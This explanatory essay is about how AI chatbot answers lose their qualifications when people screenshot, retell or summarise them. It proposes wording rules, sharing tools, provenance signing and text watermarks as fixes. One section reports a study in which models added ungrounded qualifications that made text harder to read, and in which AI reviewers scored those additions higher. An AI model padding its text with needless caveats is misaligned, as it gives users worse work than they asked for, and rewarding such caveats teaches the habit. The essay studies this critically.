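These figures show only how often a correction could have followed a claim. The researchers left out claims that depended on pictures, and people may have made the same claim on both networks without copying it. Their software matched notes to posts correctly about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the notes it attached would have been misplaced. Even with perfect matching, it could search only public posts.

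### Notes written by AI

Reusing notes saves volunteers' time, and so does having AI write them, which X began allowing in 2025. The R Street Institute examined the notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 of them, or 7.4%. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

The rule about accurate posts explains part of this difference. AI accounts can submit notes only on posts they consider misleading, but 17.6% of the human notes called the post accurate. X can't display those notes, and leaving them out raises the human rate to about 10.8% (8.9 ÷ 0.824), still well below the AI rate. AI accounts also choose which posts to write notes on, but Arora and colleagues cite a field test in which raters preferred AI notes to human notes on the same posts.

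AI has not made the rating faster. The median time from writing a note to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AI accounts might still save time by spotting a misleading post sooner, which this measure doesn't capture. Most notes of both kinds never get a verdict because they receive too few ratings.

AI notes could suit cropped answers fairly well. In four out of five of them, the stated problem was that the post lacked important context, which is usually the problem with an accurate sentence cut from a longer answer.

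### Asking the chatbot again

Someone who doubts a screenshot can also ask the chatbot the same question again, hoping it now answers correctly. Full Fact tested something similar in a trial it reported in August 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and asked again after publication.

In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Several models shared some of the earlier errors. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one corrected itself. After Full Fact debunked an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves, but two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but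 then said he wasn't the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't give the share of errors that disappeared, though the list suggests most did. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when it checked later. OpenAI also said the test didn't reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. Newer models may well do better, but the corrected answers often cited Full Fact's own articles, and nobody publishes fact checks of most things people ask chatbots in private.

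A new answer that contradicts a screenshot isn't necessarily a correction, either, and someone who asks again could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current and gave clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases.

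Better models can do little for people who don't ask again. As a rough guide,

share of the harm repaired = share of recipients who ask again × chance that the new answer is right × share of the false belief that a correction removes

Suppose one recipient in ten asks again and the new answer is right 90% of the time. Both numbers are invented. If a correction removes about half of a false claim's effect, as the experiments suggest, asking again undoes 4.5% of the harm (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5). A chatbot that was always right the second time would raise this only to 5%, while getting the correction to twice as many people would raise it to 9%.

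The person who sent a screenshot to a private chat is usually best placed to correct it. The woman who asked about her painkiller can reply directly beneath her screenshot, where her family will probably see the correction, but she can't reach the people her cousin has already forwarded the screenshot to.

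## Writing answers whose sentences stand on their own

Corrections seldom reach people who see copies of an AI answer, so the best time to prevent a misunderstanding is while the chatbot is writing. It can't control what people crop, but it can avoid sentences that mislead when read alone. The losses described so far suggest five wording rules. Nobody seems to have tested them by following real AI answers from one person to the next, so most of the evidence is indirect.

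| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put the qualification in the same sentence as the claim | Follows from counting excerpts; experiments with readers cover only percentages next to words such as "unlikely" |
| Name the population, date and source in that sentence | Partly tested: readers prefer sentences with the missing context filled in, and missing context changes some fact-checking verdicts |
| Give the specific reason for doubt instead of a generic hedge | Inferred from experiments on memory and corrections, plus one very small study of readers |
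| Don't open with a bare yes or no that later sentences take back | Inferred |
| Don't give a falsehood a sentence of its own | Inferred |

### The rules in practice

When people excerpt whole sentences, a qualification is certain to stay with its claim only if both are in the same sentence. In the closest test with readers, Wintle and colleagues found that percentage ranges helped most when they were right next to the words they explained. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same holds for a limit such as "nobody has shown that coffee is the cause".

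Leaving out the population a number describes can badly mislead readers. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* reports that ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. A reader of ChatGPT's sentence will conclude that climate change made 11% of the events worse, when it was 86% of those that researchers could assess.

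Including a date or a name in a sentence protects accurate claims and can also help readers notice bad ones. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", and cited a page from 2006. If the sentence had included the year, readers would have noticed the problem. Copilot also stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, which was an opinion the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra gave in an interview. If the sentence had included "according to Alexandr Vondra", the attribution would have stayed with it wherever people pasted it.

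*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a useful criterion for medical statements, which is whether someone who has never seen the source could understand the claim and, in principle, check it. "Risk was reduced by 34%" fails because it names neither the patients nor the comparison. But general claims about the world pass, so a chatbot could meet the criterion by deleting every mention of the study and writing "Coffee lowers the risk of dementia". Peters and Chin-Yee found this kind of broadening in models' summaries. A sentence therefore has to be self-contained without becoming more general than the evidence.

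A specific reason for doubt, such as "coffee drinkers may be healthier to begin with", is probably easier to remember than "more research is needed", and a sceptical reader can look it up.

An opening "yes" means nothing without its question, and an excerpt may leave out the "however" two sentences later. Some questions have no correct one-word answer. When Czech Radio asked Perplexity whether surrogacy is legal in the Czech Republic, Perplexity described a complete ban, although Czech law neither prohibits surrogacy nor expressly permits it. The sentence "Czech law neither bans surrogacy nor regulates it" answers the question and stays accurate when excerpted. A "yes" that needs no reservations is fine if the claim comes with it, as in "Yes, mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous."

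The rule that each sentence should be true on its own matters most in lists of myths. A chatbot might write "Mixing bleach and ammonia makes a stronger cleaner. This is a dangerous myth." The two sentences are accurate together, but someone who sees only the first might mix the chemicals and die. "Mixing bleach and ammonia doesn't make a stronger cleaner, and the fumes can kill you" is safe to copy. The rule doesn't fit every request. For example, a user who asks for a 1950s coffee advertisement has asked for sentences that are untrue on their own.

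### Decontextualization

Language-processing researchers have worked on a similar problem for years, because search engines and question-answering systems also lift single sentences out of documents. They call the solution decontextualization, a term that *Get the gist?* (2023) traces to a 2020 paper by Parikh and colleagues. Decontextualization is stricter than summarising, because a summary can rely on the question that prompted it.

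*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) sets two conditions for a rewritten sentence. A reader must be able to interpret it without the surrounding text, and it must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original was in context.

Their annotators first decided whether small edits could make a Wikipedia sentence stand alone. Roughly one sentence in ten couldn't be fixed this way, usually because it was part of a story or depended heavily on the sentences before it. The annotators then edited the rest. They replaced pronouns and vague phrases with names, completed partial names, removed connecting words such as "for instance", and added phrases saying where or when the sentence applied. They could also add a little background, such as "an English naturalist and biologist" after Charles Darwin's name.

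For example, an article on Croatia at the football World Cup has a sentence that begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The annotators replaced "their" with the team's name and added "in the FIFA World Cup". About 60% of the sentences needed such edits, and about 30% could already stand alone.

The best trained model produced a correct and sufficient rewrite in 67.5% of a sample of 100, compared with 78.5% for the human annotators. Even the annotators fell well short of 100%, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on what the judge thinks readers already know.

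Choi and colleagues also showed people answers to 150 factual questions and asked them to imagine reading on a small screen such as a phone. People preferred the standalone sentence to the original 730 times, preferred the original 426 times, and had no preference 364 times. They also preferred the standalone sentence to the whole paragraph, by 850 to 456. Annotators' rewrites were typically about a quarter longer than the originals, so this is some evidence against the objection that self-contained sentences are too dense. But the rewrites added names and places rather than expressions of doubt, and people disliked irrelevant additions. For a question about when "The Rising of the Moon" was written, they preferred the sentence that didn't explain that it is an Irish ballad about a battle.

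The definition leaves out two things that matter for shared AI answers. The first is what a sentence implies but doesn't state. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and hears that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, the reply implies "no", but the standalone version doesn't have to. Choi and colleagues deliberately excluded such implications, but in the coffee answer the implication is the whole problem. The sentence with the 25% figure would need very little editing to meet their two conditions, perhaps only "in some studies", and a stranger would still conclude that coffee protects the brain.

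They also assumed that the time and place of reading stay the same, so "thus far" stays in the Croatia sentence. But a saved screenshot may be read much later, and the sentence will be false if Croatia has won a World Cup by then.

The third condition for sentences in AI answers is therefore that someone who sees one alone, now or later, shouldn't draw a conclusion the full answer rejects.

### How much context to add

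Putting all the context into every sentence would meet all three conditions but make the answer tedious to read. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) treats the choice of how much to include as a balance between two criteria. A sentence needs enough context to have only one meaning, and it should have no more than that. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" is wrong for most of the world, and adding "In the US" fixes it. Several people are called Ann Jansson, so a sentence about one of them may need "the Swedish footballer", but not her date of birth or club.

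They make the second criterion precise by counting documents:

best version = the unambiguous version that the largest number of documents would fully support

Few documents about Jansson mention her date of birth, so adding it to a true sentence about her makes the sentence harder to confirm. In automatic fact-checking, one unsupported detail can make a checker reject an otherwise correct claim.

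Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite claims from biographies of people who share a name so that each claim would stand on its own. In a sample of 25, human judges found that 52% of the rewrites added enough context to remove ambiguity without adding too much. Only 16% did with a simpler instruction, mostly because the rewrites added too much. A more sparing method reached 24% and left the other 76% ambiguous. The balanced rewrites averaged 15 words, about twice the 7.6 of the original claims. The sample of 25 is tiny, but the lengths come from a much larger set of claims, so they give a realistic idea of how much longer standalone sentences are.

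For human readers, a better test than counting documents is whether the missing context would change the verdict on the claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses this test to evaluate fact-checking tools. Suppose that John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes healthcare regulation and wrongly call the sentence false.

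One way to test whether a claim has enough context is to write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. The developers of Claimify, a tool for extracting claims, applied this test to claims from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. About 80% of Claimify's results were satisfactory. In about 12%, the verdict changed when the missing context was restored, even though Claimify tries to make each claim complete. In the rest, the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. GPT-4o both extracted and judged the claims, and newer models may do better.

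Claimify also drops a sentence if its meaning isn't clear from context, rather than choosing an interpretation, and a chatbot could do the same. When Claimify adds context that the source only implied, it puts the addition in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

More recent systems score higher on a narrower test. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores each fact as a short core with separate labels for time, place and conditions. For example, it stores France's population as 64.5 million, with one label for the year 2026 and another to show that the figure excludes the overseas departments. Two language models judged 94% to 98% of the resulting facts self-contained. A rival method that writes full sentences scored 97% to 99%, but Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes added information that the source didn't contain.

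These scores overstate how accurate the sentences would remain when excerpted, because the judges checked only whether the system had resolved pronouns, vague descriptions and relative dates. A system could score 100% and still separate the coffee claim from the doubt raised about it four sentences later.

A closer match is MinIE, an older tool that *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) mentions in its history of the field. When MinIE shortens a statement, it separately records whether the statement is negative, how certain it is, who made it and what quantities it contains, so that shortening can't change the meaning unnoticed. AI answers lose much the same information when people pass them on. A summarising tool could record these details first, then check that the summary kept each one.

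### Whether a chatbot can hedge truthfully

Even a well-placed "probably" is useless if the chatbot adds it at random. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They asked a model each question ten times and measured how often its answers contradicted one another. If nearly all the answers agreed, they added "certain" or "very likely", and if few did, they added a weaker phrase. They then trained the model on its own answers with these hedges included.

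They scored each response by comparing its wording with the model's consistency:

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between the confidence expressed and the model's own confidence

The score, averaged across levels of confidence, is 1 when the wording matches the model's confidence perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. Three small open models initially scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores to only 0.55 to 0.59. Training them raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedge was part of the sentence, and lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

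When the training examples put the hedge in a separate sentence after the claim ("It is likely."), the models reached only 0.59 to 0.73. Eikema and colleagues suggest that models learn a hedge more easily when it fits naturally into the sentence. Putting the hedge in the same sentence as the claim also makes it harder to crop out.

Truthful hedging doesn't catch every error, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will sound certain, and its wording will still match its confidence. The method can also produce hedges that mislead when excerpted. On hard questions, more than half of the hedges were "impossible" or "almost impossible", because the models' answers varied so much. One trained model replied "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" when it didn't know who had directed the film. A stranger would read this as good evidence that Michell didn't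 direct it. "I don't know who directed it" would be truthful and much safer to share.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving them any special training. The 11 sets of questions contained only short factual questions. Liu and Cohan also made the test easier to pass by letting each model use "perhaps" in its own way, as long as it used the word consistently.

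Most models still did poorly when Liu and Cohan used the average confidence behind each of a model's hedges on one set of questions to predict its confidence on others. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on a 0-to-1 scale for similar questions, and by 0.26 for different kinds. Most models' hedges seemed to stay in a fairly stable order of confidence, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. On a measure where 1 means the same order every time, leaving out unhedged sentences lowered the agreement between rankings from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

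So readers can learn something from whether a chatbot hedges, but little from whether it wrote "possibly" or "probably". This is a good argument for giving reasons, because a reason such as "The studies followed people who had chosen to drink coffee" is true or false regardless of how confident the model was.

### When caution becomes clutter

A chatbot that follows all this advice may qualify everything it says. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise each of 77 paragraphs so that it would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. The researchers then counted ungrounded qualifications, meaning limits and doubts with no basis in the text the model had received.

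In paragraphs analysing results, the human authors wrote 0.04 qualifications per 100 words, compared with 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. Two PhD students checked 60 of the qualifications added by three models against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were justified and 3 were wrong. GPT-6 Astra also withdrew some of the authors' claims altogether, and most of those changes were justified, so it was better at spotting overclaims than at avoiding unnecessary qualifications.

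Four other PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's cautious revisions and its plain ones. They rated the cautious paragraphs harder to read (5.05 out of 7 for ease, against 5.75 for the plain ones) and said they took more effort, but answered every comprehension question correctly for both. Four readers are too few to settle the question, but the result supports the objection that qualifications make text harder to read, at least when they add nothing.

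The other worry is that readers who see a hedge in every sentence stop noticing hedges. This is plausible, because a hedge on every claim is no more informative than a disclaimer on every answer, but none of the experiments followed readers for long enough to check. The remedy is to hedge only where there is a reason to. For example, "Never mix bleach and ammonia, because the fumes can kill you" needs no added hedge.

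How a developer words the instruction also affects how many ungrounded qualifications a model adds. When Liao and colleagues asked models only to polish a paragraph, they added none. Asking them to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most. For GPT-6 Astra, an instruction to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants produced fewer than a request for a paragraph that would survive peer review, but still far more than the request to polish. The wording about evidence is therefore a better starting point than "be careful" or "anticipate criticism".

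Developers should also be wary of letting a model grade the results. Two AI reviewers gave the cautious revisions higher scores. When the researchers had another model delete only the ungrounded qualifications, the overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10. A company that trained its chatbot on such scores would teach it to add ungrounded qualifications.

Hedged text may also spread slightly less, as Stavrova and colleagues' study of tweets suggests. Losing a few readers to a more careful sentence is acceptable for the coffee claim if the others end up with a true belief, but not for the bleach warning, which is another reason to leave that warning as it is.

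### The coffee answer, rewritten

Here is a version of the coffee answer that follows the rules:

1. As of early 2026, nobody has shown that coffee prevents dementia, although coffee drinkers got it less often in some studies.
2. In studies of mostly older adults in Europe and North America, people who drank two or three cups of coffee a day were about 25% less likely to develop dementia than people who drank none, but the coffee drinkers may have been healthier to begin with.
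3. Researchers studying coffee and dementia mostly ask adults about their habits and follow their health for years, which can't fully separate coffee's effects from those of other habits.
4. If coffee does protect against dementia, caffeine's effect on the brain's adenosine receptors might be part of the reason.
5. Some studies link tea to a lower risk of dementia but can't show that tea is the cause.

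The revision drops the old closing sentence because its qualifications now appear next to the claims they limit. The main point of the old closing sentence is now the opening sentence, which answers the question without a yes or no.

Sentence 2 now uses "drank" and "were" instead of "drink" and "are", so the figure describes only the people in the studies. The dose stays in so that the neighbour who drinks eight cups a day can see the figure isn't about him. A real answer would also name the studies, but these are invented.

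Sentence 3 uses the old opening about research methods to explain the doubt. The original caffeine sentence referred to "the difference", which someone reading only that sentence wouldn't understand, so sentence 4 states the condition instead. The tea sentence had the same problem with "the studies" and "a similar pattern".

The old sentence about plant compounds that reduce inflammation is true on its own, but under the question "Does coffee prevent dementia?" it looks like a reason to say yes. Deleting it was simpler than fixing it.

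The new answer has 15 possible excerpts, 8 of which include the 25% figure. The table compares the new answer's excerpts with the original's.

| Limits in the excerpts with the 25% figure | Any length | Up to three sentences | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer: all limits | 2 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| New answer: population and other explanation | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| New answer: date and disagreement between studies | 4 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 |

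The date is easier to lose because it appears only in sentence 1. I put it there deliberately, beside "nobody has shown", because that claim could become false next year, while what happened in a finished study won't change. The real loss is that someone who sees only sentence 2 won't learn that other studies found something different.

The answer grew only from 121 words to 132, but its average sentence grew from 20 words to 26, and the sentence with the figure grew from 24 to 46. A 46-word sentence is hard to read, and people are tempted to stop copying at "none", which removes the doubt. Putting "Better health to begin with may explain why" at the start of the claim would make the doubt harder to cut off, but the sentence would be clumsier. Anyone who reads all five sentences also meets the same doubt five times. If that is too much, deleting the sentences on caffeine and tea is better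 than deleting their qualifications.

None of this stops a model from turning "may have been healthier" into "were healthier", or from dropping the clause when it paraphrases sentence 2. Sentence 1 should hold up better because its main claim is itself about the limit of the evidence. If someone retells it as people retold the forecasts, keeping little but the claim, they will still say "nobody has shown that coffee prevents dementia". But the next person may hear that as "coffee doesn't prevent dementia", which the studies don't show either.

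### A proposed test

A developer could find out whether such rewording works. The following test is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it.

1. Collect about 50 answers that specialists consider accurate, including some where the evidence is strong, and write a second version of each that follows the rules.
2. Crop: show people an answer on a phone and ask them to take the screenshot that they would send to a friend.
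3. Retell: have other people read an answer, do something else for ten minutes and then record a voice message about it.
4. Rewrite: have several companies' models summarise the answer in two sentences.
5. Give each result to fresh readers who have seen nothing else, and ask what they now believe.

For the coffee answer, the readers might rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that drinking coffee lowers a person's risk of dementia, and say whom the finding covers. Two more groups would read either the full original answer or nothing at all. For each answer and each route,

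error = size of the gap between average belief after the shared version and average belief after the full original

Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers of the full original average 35, readers of crops from it average 70, and readers of crops from the new version average 40. Measured against readers of the full original, the error would fall from 35 to 5. Ignoring the direction of each gap keeps too much belief about coffee from cancelling out too little belief about bleach. Both versions need to be compared with readers of the full original, because otherwise a new version that misled readers of its full text and readers of its crops equally would get a perfect score. Comparison with the group that reads nothing shows whether the shared version taught people anything.

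By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 180 readers per group. Two versions and three routes make six groups, and two comparison groups bring that to eight. The total is about 1,440 readers, a modest number for a company with millions of users.

Metropolitansky and Larson's method could serve as a cheaper first check. A model would judge each sentence alone and again with the full answer, and flag it if the verdict changed. This would catch a missing population or date before anyone read the text. It can't replace the readers, because AI reviewers rewarded qualifications that people found tiresome. The test should also record how long the full answer takes to read and how many people would share it, so that the developer can see how the extra wording affects both.

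## Sharing tools, source links and marks of origin

Even a well-worded sentence can't include the question, the date and every source. The company behind a chatbot can keep these attached to an answer, because it designs the share button, the copy button and the page that a shared link opens. Nobody seems to have tested whether such tools leave secondhand readers with more accurate beliefs, so the main argument for each tool is the information it preserves.

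### What a shared link opens

A link to a ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini conversation normally opens a snapshot of the conversation as it stood when the user shared it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a snapshot shared from a personal account leaves out later messages unless the user updates the link. Links from business and university workspaces open only for members of the same workspace and can include later messages.

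By default, Claude users share a chat by inviting people by email, and the link works only for them, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*. Those invited see every message sent before the chat was shared, but usually not the sender's attached files. If Claude summarised an attached rental contract, they can read the summary but usually can't check it against the contract. People with personal accounts can also create a public link, which opens for anyone who has it.

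Gemini users can share either the whole chat or one prompt with its response, according to Google. If they used a Gem, a version of Gemini with saved instructions, they can choose to include those instructions. This is an advantage over a screenshot, which would leave out an instruction such as "always argue for coffee".

| | ChatGPT, personal account | Claude, public link | Gemini, public link |
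|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest part a user can share | One response | The chat so far | One prompt and its response |
| Can the sender update the page? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can readers continue the chat? | Yes, in a private copy | No | Usually, in their own account |
| When the link stops working | When the sender deletes it | When the sender turns it off | After six months by default |

Suppose the woman who asked about her painkiller had sent her family a link instead of a screenshot. On ChatGPT or Claude, she could update the shared page after the chatbot corrected itself. The correction would appear below the wrong answer, though, and some readers would stop before they reached it. Relatives who had already read the page would have no reason to look again, and any who had continued the ChatGPT conversation would still have the old version in their own accounts. On Gemini, she would have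 to send a new link.

When a chatbot company learns of a serious error, it could put a notice at the top of every shared conversation containing it, because it runs those pages. OpenAI would only have to search its own site, whereas X has to match images to attach a note to a copied picture. None of the three companies' help pages describes such a notice. It would come too late for early readers, as Community Notes often do, but people who open an old link would still see it.

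A reader can also quote a snapshot and expect other people to find the same words there, which isn't true of a page that changes by itself. Ideally, an update would keep the earlier version. It could show both versions with their dates, so that nobody who quoted the original seems to have invented it.

### Privacy and missing context

In the summer of 2025, some people discovered that strangers could find their shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. The sharing window had included an option to let search engines find a conversation. Users had to select it, and a notice explained what it did, but Google listed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal (Nolan, 2025, *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*). OpenAI withdrew the option, which its security chief said gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident (Morris,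 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Some users may have thought they had to select it to send a chat to a friend.

Grok's problem was larger. Search engines had listed more than 370,000 of its conversations, including medical questions and at least one password, according to Nolan. Grok's share button published the conversation on a page that search engines could read, without warning users. Meta's AI app published shared chats in a public feed, which many users hadn't understood either.

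The problem came back in July 2026, when at least 200 Claude conversations appeared in search results, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Anthropic said it had given search engines no list of shared chats, which suggests that people had posted the links publicly (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*). Shared Claude pages include an instruction for search engines not to list them. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* warns that turning off a link doesn't delete copies in outside archives.

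Privacy conflicts with accuracy here, because the safest way to protect privacy is to share as little as possible. The woman with the painkiller may have mentioned a liver condition three messages earlier. Her family needs that detail to understand why the answer might not apply to them, but she may not want them to know it, so she screenshots only the last reply. Deleting links after six months also protects users, but it removes the page someone would need to check an old screenshot.

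A sharing tool could let her hide particular messages and mark the gap with "3 messages hidden". Her relatives wouldn't learn about her liver, but they would know that the answer depended on something they couldn't see.

### Share cards

Most people will keep sending pictures, so a chatbot could offer them a better one. A share card is an image that the chatbot's own share button makes, with the question, the answer, the date and the sources. A card for the rewritten coffee answer might contain the following:

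- The question: "Does coffee prevent dementia?"
- Sentence 1 of the answer, which explains that nobody has shown this.
- Sentence 2, which the user chose to share.
- The names and years of the two studies.
- The date of the answer, the name of the chatbot and the note "2 of 5 sentences".
- A short link or a square barcode that opens the full conversation.

The two sentences come to 67 words, about half the answer, and the whole card would fit on a phone screen.

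The card should include sentence 1 even if the user didn't select it. Otherwise the 25% figure would again look like a yes to the question, this time in an official-looking format. The card therefore needs the sentence that answers the question most directly, and the chatbot would have to identify it.

Answers need to name their sources in words, because readers can't tap a link in a screenshot. A description such as "a 2024 study of 5,000 Danish nurses" also gives readers some idea of the study's scope, which a small grey citation number doesn't. On a web page, the link should lead to the passage that supports the claim, which many browsers can highlight automatically. Naming a source doesn't make it a good one, and a share card would make a chatbot's sourcing errors more prominent.

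Like a screenshot, a card is only a picture, so people can crop it or fake it. Putting the date and "2 of 5 sentences" between the question and the answer, rather than in a footer, would make them harder to crop out by accident. Readers can use the link to detect a fake, because the page it opens on the company's site would show different words. The sender should also see a preview and be able to remove private details from the question, but the card should then label the question as edited.

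### Prompts at the moment of capture

A sharing tool has to appear when people would otherwise take a screenshot. Phone apps can detect screenshots, and Snapchat uses this to notify the other person in a conversation. A chatbot app could respond to a screenshot by offering a share card.

The closest experiment concerned private text messages and aimed to protect privacy, not accuracy. In it, 302 Americans aged 18 to 30 imagined receiving a message, such as a funny story or a confession of infidelity, on a phone with a new screenshot tool. In some versions, the sender had asked them not to tell anyone. In some, the tool blurred the sender's words in any screenshot, and in some it notified the sender. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how willing they would be to take a screenshot and how comfortable they would be sharing it.

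| Feature | Willingness to take a screenshot | Willingness to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Request not to tell anyone | No detectable change | 0.34 points lower |
| Blurred words | 0.60 points lower | 0.89 points higher |
| Notice to the sender | 0.37 points higher | No detectable change |

Participants saw little point in saving a blurred message and little risk in passing one on, which explains the apparent contradiction between the last two columns for blurring. The 0.89 applies to blurring without a notice; adding the notice cancelled most of the increase. The researchers had expected the notice to discourage screenshots, but the result was the opposite. All these figures describe what people said they would do in an imaginary situation.

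Blurring would be a bad idea for a chatbot. People have good reasons to pass on an answer, and someone who can't take a picture of the bleach warning may describe it from memory, which loses more. The finding that the plain request affected sharing but not capture is more useful, because it suggests that an instruction works best when it concerns what the person is about to do. "Include the question and sources?" also asks less than "don't tell anyone", since it leaves the person free to share.

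The forecasting experiments also support this, because reminding people as they spoke restored much of the reliability information. But those people were paid for accuracy and couldn't dismiss the reminder. A pop-up after every screenshot would soon annoy users, so a chatbot might show one only when the visible part of an answer omits an important limit. A pop-up also can't help when someone saves an image and sends it three weeks later, with the chatbot app closed.

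The copy button avoids this problem because it can automatically add the question, date and link to the copied text. Some news sites already add a link when readers copy a passage. People can delete these details, but keeping them takes no extra effort.

### Signed records

A share card with a link can expose a fake only if someone opens the link. Content Credentials are an attempt to build the check into the file itself. They are a form of provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, and follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For a picture, they work roughly as follows:

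1. The program that makes the picture writes down some facts about it, such as the program's name, the date and whether AI generated the picture.
2. The program computes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the file. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash.
3. It combines the facts and the hash in a record and signs the record with a secret key.
4. It attaches the record to the file, along with a certificate in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is.
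5. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, that program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.
6. The recipient's software computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and certificate.

If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the recipient knows who signed the picture and that nobody has altered it since. If the hashes don't match, something has changed, but the check doesn't show what.

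An ordinary screenshot doesn't include the original file's record of origin, because the phone copies only the colours on the display into a new file. Chat windows display text, so there is usually no signed file to begin with. Many apps also discard attached records when they compress pictures. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a picture is fake.

The standard would suit share cards better. If the chatbot company signed each card when the user saved it, a recipient could confirm that the company made it and that no one had changed "nobody has shown" to "scientists have shown". This would work only if the messaging app kept the record and the recipient looked at it. Phone makers could sign screenshots too, but the signature would prove only what was on the display. Someone could rewrite the answer in a browser, take a screenshot and get a valid signature for a false quotation.

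### Watermarks in the words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Because the pattern is in the words, not the file, it remains in pasted text and in text that software extracts from a screenshot.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known method in 2023. Before the model chooses each word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary, more or less at random, into marked and unmarked words. It then makes the marked words slightly more likely. After "coffee", for example, "drinkers" might be marked and "consumers" unmarked, while after "tea" it could be the other way round. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the marked words. The test is

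z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of words in the passage, g is the number of marked words, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the program marks each time. A passage without a watermark should contain about γT marked words by chance, so the top of the fraction is the surplus. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. A z of 2 means that the surplus is twice that size.

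Suppose the program marks half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and 70% of the words in a passage turn out to be marked. The formula then simplifies:

z = (0.7T − 0.5T) / (0.5√T) = 0.4√T

z grows with the square root of the passage's length, so doubling it takes four times as many words. The last column gives the approximate chance that a passage without a watermark would score at least as high.

| Passage | Words | z | Chance without a watermark |
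|---|---|---|---|
| About the length of the original sentence with the 25% figure | 25 | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| The rewritten sentence with the figure | 46 | 2.7 | 1 in 300 |
| A long paragraph | 100 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| A short answer | 200 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

A one-in-44 chance of a false alarm makes the test useless for checking messages in bulk. If a platform tested a million 25-word messages written by people and flagged every z of at least 2, it would wrongly flag more than 20,000. Raising the threshold to 4 would leave about ten false alarms, but a 25-word passage would then need 23 marked words. If a watermark marks 70% of words on average, fewer than 1% of watermarked passages of that length would have that many. So a detector can identify most full answers but hardly any single sentences, which are what people tend to share.

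The 70% may also be too optimistic for factual writing. After "The capital of France is", a model has only one good next word, whether or not the program has marked it. An answer full of names and figures gives the program fewer chances to steer the wording than a poem does. Real systems count tokens instead of whole words, which gives them slightly more to count but doesn't change the basic problem.

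A detector also needs the right key. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with SynthID, which is based on the same general idea, but Google's detector can't identify answers from companies that use another method or none. Someone trying to trace an anonymous sentence would have to try several companies' detectors, and a negative result from all of them wouldn't prove that a person wrote it.

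### Genuine, accurate and complete

Tests of origin don't establish whether an answer is true or complete. DuckDuckGo's false claim about Donald Trump's death could pass them all, as could the incomplete sentence with the 25% figure. A friend's correct explanation, in their own words, of why the coffee studies can't show cause would fail them.

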